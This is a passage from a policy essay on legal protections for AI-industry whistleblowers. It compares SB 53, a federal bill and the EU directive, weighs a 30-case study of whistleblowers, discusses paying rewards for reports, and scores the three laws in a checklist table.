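A similar distinction would improve Gitau and colleagues' most controversial proposal. They would protect public disclosures when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent. They exclude classified information, but most of what an AI company knows about dangerous capabilities isn't classified. Congress could protect a public statement that a model gives dangerous help with pathogens while leaving publication of the instructions themselves unprotected.

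Employers also fear reports made in bad faith. The bill's reasonable-belief test screens out some of them. Under the procedure the bill borrows from aviation law, the Labor Department can also order someone who brings a frivolous or bad-faith complaint to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees. That is very little compared with what a company spends on lawyers, and employers could fairly ask for more. But a large penalty would also frighten honest workers who aren't sure they can prove their case.

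### Whether to pay whistleblowers

Grassley's bill offers no reward for reporting. Beri and Baker (2026) argue in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* that an AI whistleblower programme should pay one. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, then researched each for 1.5 to 3 hours. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries.

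| What happened | Cases out of 30 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Someone retaliated against the whistleblower | 17 to 20 | 57–67% |
| Reporting harmed the whistleblower's career | 13 to 17 | 43–57% |
| The whistleblower sought anonymity | 4 | 13% |
| The whistleblower had an apparent moral motive | At least 26 | At least 87% |
| The whistleblower had a financial motive | 8 | 27% |

The ranges reflect cases where the public record was unclear, not the error from a small sample. Even if Beri and Baker had drawn these 30 people at random from all whistleblowers, the true rate of retaliation could plausibly be between about 40 and 80 per cent.

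The sample isn't random, because people had to become well known to get on the lists. A dramatic dismissal attracts reporters, so the figures may overstate how often employers retaliate. Anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous, so 13 per cent is probably far too low an estimate of their share, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. The sample also includes only cases in which the whistleblower eventually got the information out. It omits people who gave up or never spoke, the people a new law is mostly meant to help.

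The study is good evidence that retaliation can follow a report in many kinds of organisation, and that whistleblowers usually report more than once. Half of them first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83 per cent made their final report outside it. A law that protected only internal reports would therefore not have covered most of the final reports.

The study of 30 whistleblowers can't show that rewards work, because only four of them used a legal procedure that could have paid them and the study has no comparison group of similar people who stayed silent. Beri and Baker base their argument for rewards on the SEC's programme and other research, including a 2023 review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report. They suggest paying whistleblowers at least as much as the SEC does, which is 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fine. Their argument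 is reasonable, though an experiment can't reproduce the choice of an engineer who might lose a job worth $557,000 a year.

Rewards could attract false tips. Beri and Baker argue that these do little harm as long as they seldom lead to a penalty, but keeping such penalties rare requires enough staff to check the tips. In fiscal 2024 the SEC received about 24,980 tips and paid 47 whistleblowers, and critics say it has only 30 to 50 people to sort the tips. Rewards might also weaken people's moral reasons for speaking, but experiments on this have had conflicting results.

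A share of a fine is also worth little if the fine is small. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a 30 per cent reward would be at most $300,000, or about six and a half months' pay for that engineer. The SEC's programme pays only when penalties exceed $1 million, so under the same rule a report of a single SB 53 violation would earn nothing. And if she warned of a danger that broke no law, there would be no fine to share. Rewards would therefore encourage reports of breaches much more than the early warnings that AI whistleblower laws are meant to bring out. A fund that paid a dismissed worker's living costs while her case ran might do more to encourage early warnings.

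Congress has considered rewards in one area of AI policy, the export of AI chips. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report illegal exports a share of the fines, which suits an offence with a clear rule and a large penalty. In May 2026 Senator John Barrasso asked the Senate to take the bill out of committee by unanimous consent (Congressional Record, 2026).

### A checklist for three laws

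In the table, 2 means the text gives workers a rule they can rely on, 1 means the rule is partial or uncertain, and 0 means there is no rule. The scores cover only the wording, not how well courts or agencies apply it. The SB 53 column leaves out the help Californians can get from section 1102.5.

| Stage of the case | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | 1: safety staff only | 1: employees and contractors, but not a tester the developer doesn't pay | 2: almost anyone who learns of a breach through work |
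| Which warnings | 1: catastrophic risks and breaches of the act | 1: smaller dangers too, if the company failed to respond | 1: breaches of EU law |
| Who may receive them | 1: officials and managers, with doubt about Congress | 1: adds Congress, but not the press | 2: includes the public in some cases |
| Secrecy agreements | 1: banned for safety staff, with doubt about those who have left | 1: can't waive her rights, but companies can keep using them | 2: can't waive her rights, and countries must penalise hindering a report |
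| Forced arbitration | 0: allowed | 2: banned | 2: banned |
| Time to file | 2: probably three years | 1: probably 90 days | 0: each country decides |
| Route to a court | 2: immediate | 2: after 180 days without a decision | 1: depends on the country |
| Interim relief | 2: she can petition a court | 1: an order that courts may not enforce | 1: a right without a set procedure |
| Proof | 2: contributing factor | 2: contributing factor | 2: presumption with no time limit |
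| Compensation | 1: legal fees, and probably damages | 2: double back pay, with doubt about equity | 1: full compensation under national law |
| Penalty for retaliation | 0: none of its own | 0: none beyond what she is paid | 1: countries must set one |

The totals are 13, 14 and 15 out of 22, but a worker's chances depend on which stages matter in her case. A researcher in Berlin has the strongest presumption of the three, but she can lose her claim if she waits a month to challenge her dismissal. A researcher in San Francisco has years to sue, though an arbitration clause may keep her out of court.

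The federal bill doesn't displace state whistleblower laws, so the San Francisco researcher could use it alongside SB 53. To keep her federal claim, she would have to complain to the Labor Department within 90 days. She could ask a California court for a temporary order while the department investigated, and later take the federal claim to a jury regardless of any agreement she had signed.
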